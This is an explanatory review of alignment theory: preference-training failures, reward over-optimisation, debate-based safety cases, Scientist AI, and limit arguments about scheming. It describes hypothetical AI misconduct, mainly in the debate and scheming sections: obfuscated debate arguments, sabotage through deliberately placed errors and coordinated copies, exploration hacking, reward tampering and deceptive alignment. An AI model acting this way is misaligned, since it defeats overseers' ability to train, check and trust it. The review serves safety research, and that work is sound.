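| Before | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| After | 96% | 4% | 0.02% |

"No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" before the move and about 170 times as likely after it, so training has succeeded as measured by the DPO loss.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own answers. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so they were similar in the way "No" and "Never" are.

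The theory, which again assumes gradient flow, describes the direction of each step, so displacement can begin long before convergence, and further training doesn't necessarily reverse it. The loss on "No" and "Never" doesn't depend on the probability of "Yes", so policies with very different probabilities for "Yes" can have the same loss. The implicit bias of training determines which of these policies it reaches, and here that affects safety. The most effective remedy was to train only on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar in the model's internal representations, which prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that directly rewards preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

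### Optimising a flawed reward for too long

Even when training can reach the optimum, the reward model may be wrong about which answers are good. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has a useful example: the 2026 paper describes three answers with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, to which the reward model gives 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The first two start at 49% each and the third at 2%. On typical answers the reward model ranks correctly, but its top score goes to the worst answer. The formula for the optimum gives:

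| β | Probability of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| limit β → 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising as β falls, but true quality peaks and then drops. This happens whether or not the model learns to pursue reward as a goal.

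Stopping early can do better than any row in the table. With no KL penalty and a learning rate of 1, policy-gradient training reaches a true quality of about 0.90 after 1,400 steps, because the worst answer is still too rare to grow much and takes over only after about 35,000 steps. Training changes the probability of rare answers slowly, which holds back the worst answer here just as it held back the best answer in the first example. Shang and colleagues proved more generally that errors in the rewards of sufficiently rare answers have little effect over a fixed training time. As with noisy labels in supervised learning, the stopping time matters because the target is flawed.

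Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their finding that true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declines. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar curve in 2024 for methods like DPO that have no separate reward model.

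Aouad and colleagues asked how the best K depends on the number of human comparisons, M. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the largest possible gain is

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further than K ≈ log(pM) brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. With p = 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

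They tested this with a 70-billion-weight model as the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The best true reward grew with √(log M), which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest model with noise-free labels. Plain log M fitted that case almost as well, so the data clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M but only weakly favour √(log M) over log M. They sampled many answers from the starting model and either picked the highest-scoring one or reweighted them all, without training a policy. Their results therefore show how far to move from the starting model, but not how many training steps that takes.

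*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover as optimization against a reward model increases. If the reward model only adds a constant to every true reward, for example, its rankings are correct and picking the highest score can't do harm. Because the pattern varies, developers can't infer a safe stopping point from the reward model's score alone.

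### Finding the best answer may be enough

Developers who need only the best answer may not need the full optimal policy. Earlier work had shown that about 1/ε human comparisons are enough to bring the whole policy within ε of the RLHF optimum. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) proved that only about log(1/ε) are enough if the measure is the expected loss from choosing the answer that the reward model ranks highest. With constants of one and ε = 0.001, that is about 7 comparisons instead of 1,000. In a simulation, the loss from the top-ranked answer quickly approached zero even though the policy that collected the comparisons was still random.

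This reply is persuasive for systems that use best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. In the first three-answer example, drawing 3,000 samples from the starting model and choosing among them with an accurate reward model would find the best answer 95% of the time, without any policy training. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, so low reward variance doesn't matter here either.

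But Kang's result is about the number of human comparisons, not training steps, and it assumes the reward model fits the data exactly. It also covers only the top-ranked answer, whereas users of an ordinary chatbot get answers sampled from the policy, including occasional bad ones. The proof requires a minimum gap between the best answer and the rest, and a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. That last condition fails in the over-optimisation example, where the reward model gives its highest score to the worst answer and best-of-100 sampling would return that answer 87% of the time.

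## Can a proof about converged training support a safety case?

Preference training can stop well short of the optimum that its theory describes. Some researchers still hope to use proofs about such optima as evidence in a safety case for a future model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety cases come from other industries. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

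The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, proposed in a 2025 research agenda to combine asymptotic guarantees with separate theoretical and experimental evidence that training will converge. The team chose this approach because tests on current models may be too weak to establish safety, while full formal verification may be too hard. It expects a finished safety case to also include tests of a model's behaviour and internals, and admits that it is far from being able to write one.

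The team began with honesty because many of the ways a misaligned model could cause large-scale harm involve deception. Its worked example relies on debate.

### The debate safety case

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue about the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a slightly superhuman research agent trained this way. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

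The argument depends on the equilibrium of the debate game, the point at which neither model could do noticeably better by changing its strategy. It has four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A proof that efficient equilibrium strategies exist, and rewards that have stopped rising | Evidence that real training finds these strategies |
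| At equilibrium, the agent is nearly always right | A theorem about the rules of the debate | Evidence that judges are reliable and that small errors don't change the conclusion |
| The error rate stays low in deployment | Continued training on the agent's work | Evidence that training keeps up with changes in behaviour |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | A limit on how the agent could combine its errors |

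Mathematics can prove that good strategies exist and that they lead to the same answers as a much longer process in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. It can't prove that this longer process finds the truth, which depends partly on the judges. The theorems also don't show that training reached the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument along these lines.

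### Arguments that are easy to make and hard to refute

One debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the challenged subclaim is simple enough for the human judge to settle. A dishonest debater can exploit this process with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time.

Suppose a debater claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. When the opponent picks a range, the debater divides it into ten again. Both can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so both know that the argument is wrong somewhere. But finding the error means finding a factor, and the smaller one could be any prime up to about 10³⁰⁸. The dishonest debater only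 has to divide ranges for about 308 rounds, and an opponent who guesses has roughly one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of picking the range that contains the factor every time.

Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had appeared in debate experiments. In these forms of debate, training to equilibrium doesn't help, because obfuscation can be a good strategy for a debater with limited computing power. UK AISI notes that theory therefore predicts that such debates will not converge to honesty.

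### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover (Alice), splits a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator (Bob), gives the probability that each is true. Alice chooses a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, and wins the bet if Bob's next set of probabilities contradicts his previous estimate in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgement settles the bet.

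Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that this probability is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though Bob hasn't found the false subclaim.

But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by casting slight doubt on every subclaim, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. If a conclusion needs a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, ρ is 50, because an error about any one of those 50 would reverse the result.

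The false primality argument is unstable because it holds only if every range is free of factors. An honest debater with a real prime could list 100 runs of the quick test, each with a different random number, and claim that the number passed most of them. It would pass all 100, so 50 results would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, and ρ is only 2.

If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a correct answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are a difficult case because one false step can invalidate them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such steps with software. Their own theorem is an example of the risk, since an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of them later found and corrected.

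### How close to equilibrium must training get?

The corrected theorem considers an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then gives his best response. It guarantees that more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of Alice's answers are correct if both models are within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

of the best reward available to them, where d is the number of times a debate splits a claim. The theorem also requires that Alice can answer every subclaim and that her argument is stable, on all but that same tiny fraction of questions.

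With ρ = 4 and ε = 1%, the guarantee is at least 95% correct answers, and the requirements are:

| Depth d | Average reward that honesty guarantees Alice | Allowed shortfall from the best reward | Debates before a useful training signal (constant of one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1 million |

The last bet in a debate can win or lose up to 1, so at depth 10 the allowed shortfall is tiny. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can tell whether training succeeded from Alice's average reward. But if the rewards of individual debates vary by about 0.1, measuring the average to within 2 × 10⁻⁹ at depth 10 would take around 10¹⁵ debates. For comparison, the whole reinforcement-learning stage of Instella-MoE used about 717,000 sampled answers. Shallow debates are much more practical, since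 the same calculation gives about 7 million debates at depth 3.

The theorem also puts an upper bound on how much more computation Bob needs than Alice, but this bound is high. With ten subclaims per round, depth 3, a 1,000-bit question and constants set to one, the bound is about 6 × 10²² calls to Alice's strategy, though Bob might need far fewer.

The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs Bob by a form of gradient descent that needs the true answers at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, so real training has to find an equally good Bob without the true answers. They recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, to keep Bob close to the best response to Alice.

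### A protocol in which the opponent need not learn

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes much of the uncertainty about Bob. Alice has to say which subclaims are true, and Bob solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to check whether her argument is too sensitive to errors. She loses if it is. Otherwise, the same calculation gives the probability with which Bob should pick each subclaim for the next round.

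For example, suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most of the 99 do not. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking one she is wrong about. He doesn't need to know which papers those are, and a fixed program could play his part without any training.

Li and colleagues proved that honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Their guarantee also covers every individual question, while the older one holds only on average. A debater still has to learn to be honest, however, and the training signal can be weak. At depth d, a false answer is guaranteed to lose only a fraction 1/ρ^d of debates. With ρ = 4 and depth 3, that is one debate in 64, so it would take about 290 debates on the same question to expose a lie with 99% probability. At depth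 10, it would take 4.8 million.

They also proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for answers can do fundamentally better. A developer who wants a stronger signal therefore needs shallower or more stable arguments, or some further assumption about how people judge. The paper contains no training experiments.

### What could show that training converged?

Buhl and colleagues would start by checking that further training brings little improvement. That is weak evidence of convergence, since the average reward can level off while the best answer is still very rare, as in preference training. They also note that efficient algorithms can solve small games of this kind when a table lists every strategy. A neural network's strategies don't fit in such a table, and Buhl and colleagues expect that the constants could be bad for debate.

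The model itself might also prevent convergence. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model could prevent training from reinforcing certain actions by avoiding them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The reward would level off, as it does at an equilibrium, even though better strategies remained untried. Buhl and colleagues call for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward, but they don't know how to get a robust one. One suggestion is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. A fall in her reward would show that the pair had not reached equilibrium, but the absence of a fall wouldn't show that they had, because Bob may have failed to find a better strategy.

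UK AISI points out that standard learning theory guarantees near-optimal results only for convex problems, and training a neural network is not one. It hopes for theories that describe real networks more closely, such as singular learning theory.

No published work seems to measure how far trained debaters are from the predicted equilibrium. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training reduces how much models exploit flaws in the reward during reinforcement learning from AI feedback. That would make debate training useful, but a model can exploit its reward less and still be far from equilibrium.

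Experiments without training can test other parts of the argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used 200 debates in which one model defended a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each. The contrast in its title matters because the debate safety case relies on AI models to simulate human judges. If simulated judges benefit less from debate than people do, debaters could reach equilibrium and still learn to give wrong answers.

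### Errors that a model chooses

Even a proven error rate may not be enough for a safety case. At one error per 10,000 answers, a model that gives a million answers will get about 100 wrong. If these errors are random, most will probably do little harm. But UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model might choose which answers to get wrong.

Suppose the million answers are actions in 1,000 separate runs of 1,000 actions each, and sabotage takes five bad actions in the same run. If the errors are random, a particular run has about a 1 in 13 million chance of containing five or more. At the same average error rate, a model that chose where to make its 100 errors could put five in each of 20 runs and sabotage all 20.

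Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible and propose calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate. In this example the expected number is 0.1 per run, which doesn't rule out the 20 sabotaged runs. Resetting the datacentre prevents the runs from communicating, but Buhl and colleagues recognise that copies of one model could still coordinate by following the same rule, such as misbehaving only on a rare kind of task.

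They also limit the argument to low-stakes settings, in which a few decisions can't do much damage, and rely on continued training to correct bad behaviour. If h is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions between updates, the total loss over T decisions is at most a constant times

$$h\,k\sqrt{T} + h\,\varepsilon\,T$$

The first term is the harm from learning during deployment, and the second is the harm from the remaining error rate. With k = 100, a million decisions and constants of one, the first term equals 100,000 worst-case errors and the second equals 100. The two become equal only after 10¹² decisions. The bound may be very pessimistic, but it doesn't support an error rate of one in 10,000 over a realistic deployment.

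In high-stakes settings, a single bad action could be catastrophic, so developers can't rely on later training to correct it. Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for these settings, such as using debate to check possible actions before the agent takes one.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is another proposal whose safety argument starts from an optimum. Its main component is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that one statement is true given others. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want the Predictor to predict what people and AI agents will do without developing goals of its own.

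In one part of the plan, most text would enter the training set as a record of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company states that its product is safe, the record is evidence that the company said so, not proof that the product is safe. The other part is consequence-invariant training, in which the Predictor gets no reward for what its predictions cause. It can forecast the effects of installing a software patch, but causing those effects doesn't improve its score.

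The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule. The paper requires the training objective to be zero for the posterior and positive for every other set of predictions, but it doesn't give a finished training method that meets this requirement. At the optimum, the Predictor would be honest in the sense that it would report the posterior whatever the consequences. Its predictions could still be wrong if the data were poor.

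More compute is supposed to bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, and more informative data is supposed to bring the posterior closer to the truth. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior as compute grows, but they give no rate. From this assumption they prove that the Predictor's unjustified certainty becomes vanishingly rare as training continues. Without a rate, nobody can use the proof to calculate how many training steps this takes.

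Even with the exact posterior, the safety argument assumes that the total risk added over the whole deployment stays below a limit. A guardrail withholds any prediction whose release would, by the Predictor's own estimate, raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a threshold or more, but smaller increases can accumulate. With a threshold of 0.1, it would allow a release that adds 0.05, and if 100 such increases added up, the probability of harm would rise from 1% to 60%.

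For imperfect training, they prove a bound that holds at every step and so doesn't need convergence. They group all possible Predictors into bands of nearly equal training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that fraction. Then

$$\Pr(\text{training gives a dangerous Predictor}) \le C\,R$$

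If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The proof is short algebra, so the safety argument depends on whether R and C are actually small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. Tests could show that a proposed value of R is too small, but they couldn't prove that it is large enough.

They argue that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot's guardrail must wrongly approve 10,000 messages to harm 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and without it the fraction could be much larger. If a single tendency to underestimate this kind of harm caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors had it, R would be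 at least 0.01.

They argue that C should be small because training never rewards harm, so nothing directly pushes it towards dangerous Predictors. But training can strongly favour a property that is not part of its objective. One example is the depth-2 diagonal network with inputs (1, 2) and target 5, when its starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Gradient flow ends with a first coefficient above 0.004 in roughly 70% of runs. Among random networks that fit the same data point, only about 1 in 140,000 has a first coefficient that large, so training makes this property about 100,000 times as common. The property has nothing to do with danger, but the result shows that C can be large by accident.

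The proposal also departs from current practice. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or add assumptions that don't fit how leading models are usually trained. Bengio and colleagues say their Predictor should not start from a pre-trained language model, so measurements of how today's models converge may reveal little about it. *AI Safety* treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

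### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on the decision to deploy a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards from the start, record how they reduced each risk, decide who accepts the remaining risk, and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the system. Without this work, a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. They also report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

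Earlier work from UK AISI partly answers the criticism that safety cases cover only finished models. The team uses outlines of safety cases mainly to find gaps in alignment methods and turn them into problems for specialists. The debate safety case also covers how developers train the agent and keep training it in deployment, so the criticism applies better to arguments based on capability tests.

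The demand for a proper estimate of risk is harder to meet. Buhl and colleagues treat each of their four claims as either true or false, though they say a real safety case should use probabilities. If each claim had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. Nobody yet has a sound basis for choosing a probability for the claim that training reached equilibrium.

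## Can limit arguments predict what goals a model will learn?

The debate safety case relies on a limit argument that training will go well, but some forecasts that training will go badly also rely on limits. These forecasts infer a model's goals from what training would eventually select. The most discussed one concerns scheming (also called deceptive alignment), in which a model performs well in training because this helps it gain power later.

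Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, suggested 0.1% or less for scheming that arises spontaneously. Much of this disagreement is about whether limit arguments can help predict what happens in real training.

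### Does unlimited reinforcement learning produce a reward-seeker?

The oldest of these arguments runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward if it tries every action in every situation often enough.
2. Developers use reinforcement learning to train capable models.
3. Therefore, a capable model will pursue reward for its own sake, and may tamper with whatever computes its reward.

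The first premise is a theorem for methods such as Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The theorem assumes unlimited exploration. Suppose a large reward lies behind 50 choices between two actions, and any wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses at random reaches the reward about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, and until then the reward has no effect on what it learns. This is over a billion times the number of attempts in Instella-MoE's reinforcement-learning stage.

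Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target. Turner argued that the theorem doesn't apply to real agents because they don't explore everything, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner also objected to inferring motive from behaviour, because reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and that computation need not be about reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) repeats Turner's example of a robot that is rewarded for picking up trash. Training strengthens a circuit that reaches for trash when trash is in view, and the circuit works without any concept of reward.

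As long as reward arrives exactly when trash reaches the bin, a robot that wants a clean floor and a robot that wants reward behave identically, and more training of the same kind can't separate them. Unlimited exploration would separate them because it would include situations where pressing the reward button gives more reward than cleaning. The optimal policy would press the button in those situations, whatever its motive. The limit argument therefore depends on rare situations that a finite run leaves out. A model could also deliberately avoid these situations during training, which is called exploration hacking.

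The best answer to Turner is that a training method can build a network that seeks reward even if nothing in the method specifies reward-seeking. The writer Gwern gives an example in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, in which one of two levers pays out. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the payout moves to the right. A second network, which has memory, is trained in the same way, but it is shown its past rewards and the levers are swapped many times during training. After a swap, it fails a few times and then changes levers, even though its weights are frozen.

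In effect, the second network estimates where the reward is. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network initially puts the probability of a swap at 0.1%. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four, so after five failures in a row a swap is slightly more likely than not. Whether training produces such a network depends on the tasks, the network and the amount of training, as Gwern also says. The example refutes the claim that reinforcement learning never produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning usually produces them.

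Language models further support the argument. They learn what reward is during pre-training, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from its first step. Turner has since accepted this point. Developers' rewards are also imperfect. If a coding model can get more reward by passing a faulty test than by following instructions, the behavioral selection model implies a selection pressure against following instructions.

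### A finite-time version of the argument

*Physics of RL* (2026) analyses how reward-seeking grows during training instead of reasoning from the limit. It divides a model's answers into those reached by reasoning about reward and those reached using task-specific skills. Reward-seeking spreads if it earns more reward at first, if it carries over between tasks better than task-specific skills do, and if the tasks are diverse. Reward-seeking need not develop even in an infinitely long run, because the model could memorise a good action for every training situation.

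A simplified calculation along these lines shows how long the limit can take to arrive. Suppose 0.01% of a model's answers reason about reward at the start, and these always earn full reward. The other answers earn it half the time at first and improve with practice, but only in the environment where the practice happened. The habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully to all environments. With exact policy gradients, a learning rate of 1 and every environment included in each step, the times are:

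| Number of environments | Steps until half the answers reason about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴³⁴⁶ |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ |
| 1,000 | about 8,200 |

Reward-seeking eventually comes to dominate in all three cases. With one environment, though, the other answers become almost perfect long before then, which leaves almost no advantage to reinforce. The starting probability matters just as much. If 1% of answers reason about reward at the start, ten environments are enough to raise that share to 50% in about 13,000 steps.

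These assumptions favour reward-seeking, and the full model is hardly more realistic, as its author acknowledges. But this is a better kind of argument than the original because researchers could measure its inputs. The author proposes measuring them in small language models built for the purpose.

### The simplicity argument

A different forecast starts from the many models that would all score perfectly in training. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, contrasts two pictures of how training chooses among them. With high path dependence, similar runs can end at very different models, so a forecaster has to follow the route. With low path dependence, similar runs all end at essentially the same model, the simplest one that fits. On the second picture, the argument is:

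1. Training is so varied that only a model that fully understands the developers' aim can score perfectly.
2. Of the models that score perfectly, training ends at the simplest, whatever its route.
3. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because any such goal gives it a reason to score well. An honest model's goal has to match the developers' aim, which is complicated.
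4. Therefore, training ends at a deceptive model.

Premises 1 and 2 each rely on a limit. Hubinger describes the first as the limit of adversarial training, which here means adding situations that expose wrong goals until none are left. The second requires training to last until the path it took no longer affects the result. Theorists have proved that some small networks are implicitly biased towards simple solutions, but often only when the starting weights are tiny or the training runs are extremely long.

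Hubinger also describes a force against deception. A deceptive model has to work out repeatedly that appearing aligned serves its goal, which takes computation that an honest model doesn't need. A bias towards fast solutions would therefore favour honest models.

Hubinger describes a different course of training when path dependence is high. A model first learns rough stand-ins for the developers' aim. For example, one agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Later the model learns how training works. Correcting its goals to match the developers' aim would then take many small changes, but making its existing goals long-term would bring top scores at once, because the model would act as if it shared that aim. After that, its score no longer depends on what its goals are, so training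 puts little pressure on them to change.

This account keeps premise 1 but drops premise 2. If the training situations don't cover every case, a rough goal may already score well enough that neither change improves the score much.

### How much would simplicity matter?

Carlsmith doubts that the advantage of a simple goal is large. Every capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, so a simpler goal saves only the difference in the information needed to aim at one concept rather than another. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, those 50 bits take up one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

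But whether 50 bits is small depends on premise 2. The 50 weights needed to store the goal are negligible if the goal only has to fit in the model. But if training behaves like a random draw in which each extra bit halves a model's probability, a model that needs 50 extra bits is about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger seems to have such a draw in mind, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way.

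The simplicity premise doesn't clearly favour schemers over reward-seekers either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a similar reason for expecting reward-seekers, which is that reward is a simple goal and a model can pursue it without unnecessary reasoning about means and ends.

### Counting the possible models

The counting argument relies on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. According to this argument, more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to behave well honestly, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict version and doesn't accept it, because the two groups of goals may differ in ways that affect training. Similarly, if Bob prefers Mexican food, knowing that his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one hardly helps predict where he will eat.

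Carlsmith also replies with a numerical example in which there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every honest one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel the imbalance, and the reference budget has a million. This works only if the steps affect the two groups differently. A schemer that behaves perfectly in training has the same loss as an honest model, so the selection has to come from a side effect, such as the extra computation that scheming requires. He thinks this difference may well be large enough for training to select against schemers, and considers it a key source of hope.

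He finds a "hazy" version of the argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to expect otherwise. He admits this reasoning is informal and unprincipled.

Belrose and Pope reject both versions because the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. They give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Since there are 19,999 possible sums, a function picked at random from those that fit the training problems would get only about one in 20,000 of the others right, yet the trained network generalised. Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks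 often lay close to the good one that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5% of the time.

Belrose and Pope attribute the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility. Its results depend on how the possibilities are divided, and gradient descent does not make all functions equally likely.

This refutes the argument that counts functions, but Hubinger and others replied that one should count programs or weight settings instead. Suppose a program is 20 bits long, and any bits the function doesn't need can take any value. A function that needs 5 bits has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs, while one that needs 15 bits has only 32, so a random program is far more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complicated one. Under this count, networks should generalise, and schemers could still be in the majority.

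The reply preserves the form of the argument but leaves it without evidence. Listing possible goals is easy, but nobody knows how many weight settings of a large network correspond to each one. The weighted argument also depends on premise 2, because the count predicts the result of training only if training resembles a random draw from all the weight settings that fit.

One comment on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment in which moving the coin in a few percent of CoinRun's training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Countless stranger rules would also have fit those levels, so the result is good evidence against crude counting arguments about simple agents. It is weaker evidence about a model capable of scheming, which would pass such tests whatever its goal.

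The behavioral selection model gives a more general reason to doubt all these forecasts. In its simplest version, three kinds of model earn the highest possible reward: reward-seekers, schemers, and models with a mix of narrower motives that together happen to produce the right behaviour. Selection doesn't favour any of the three even in the limit, so the outcome depends on what training starts with and which solutions are easiest to reach. In a real run, motives that earn less than the maximum can survive too, because developers don't optimise behaviour arbitrarily hard. Developers also test models and change the training when they dislike the results, which alters what gets selected. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motives.

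### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the idea of a preferred solution precise. It concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability based on a prior and on how well it fits the data. To compare two solutions, one adds up the probability of all the weight settings around each. Minus the logarithm of that total is the free energy, and for n training examples it is approximately

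$$F \approx nL + c\,\log n$$

L is the lowest average loss in the region, and c is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity usually written λ. The solution with the lower free energy is more probable.

The coefficient, c, describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the required fit gets tighter. The fraction of the region with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^c. For a single weight with loss w², the loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum when w is within 0.01 of zero, and c is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, and c is 1/4. Large networks have many flat directions, so their coefficients can be far lower than the number of weights suggests.

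The preferred solution can change as the data grow. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 2, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 7:

| Examples n | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 124 | 148 | simple |
| 4,170 | 475 | 475 | about equal |
| 10,000 | 1,118 | 1,064 | complex |

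The switch is sharp, since roughly 520 additional examples change the odds from ten to one in favor of the simple solution to ten to one against it.

The theory's third forecast concerns goals. If gradient training behaves like Bayesian learning, and an honest and a deceptive solution have exactly the same loss, then with enough data training favors the one with the lower coefficient. But even a tiny difference in loss can change this result. Over Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion tokens, treated as independent examples, a loss difference of one billionth adds 7,100 to the free energy of the solution with the higher loss. The complexity term could offset this only if the coefficients differed by at least about 240. So if scheming raised the loss even slightly, the loss would probably outweigh simplicity in pre-training. This could be different in fine-tuning, which uses far fewer examples.

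Researchers dispute whether the theory describes gradient training, and the main evidence that it does is indirect. Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared how often gradient descent reaches a given solution with how often random weights that fit the data produce it. Hubinger calls the two probabilities pretty similar. Carlsmith accepts the result as weak evidence that the path training takes doesn't affect the outcome, but still guesses that it does, because gradient descent has to build a model step by step.

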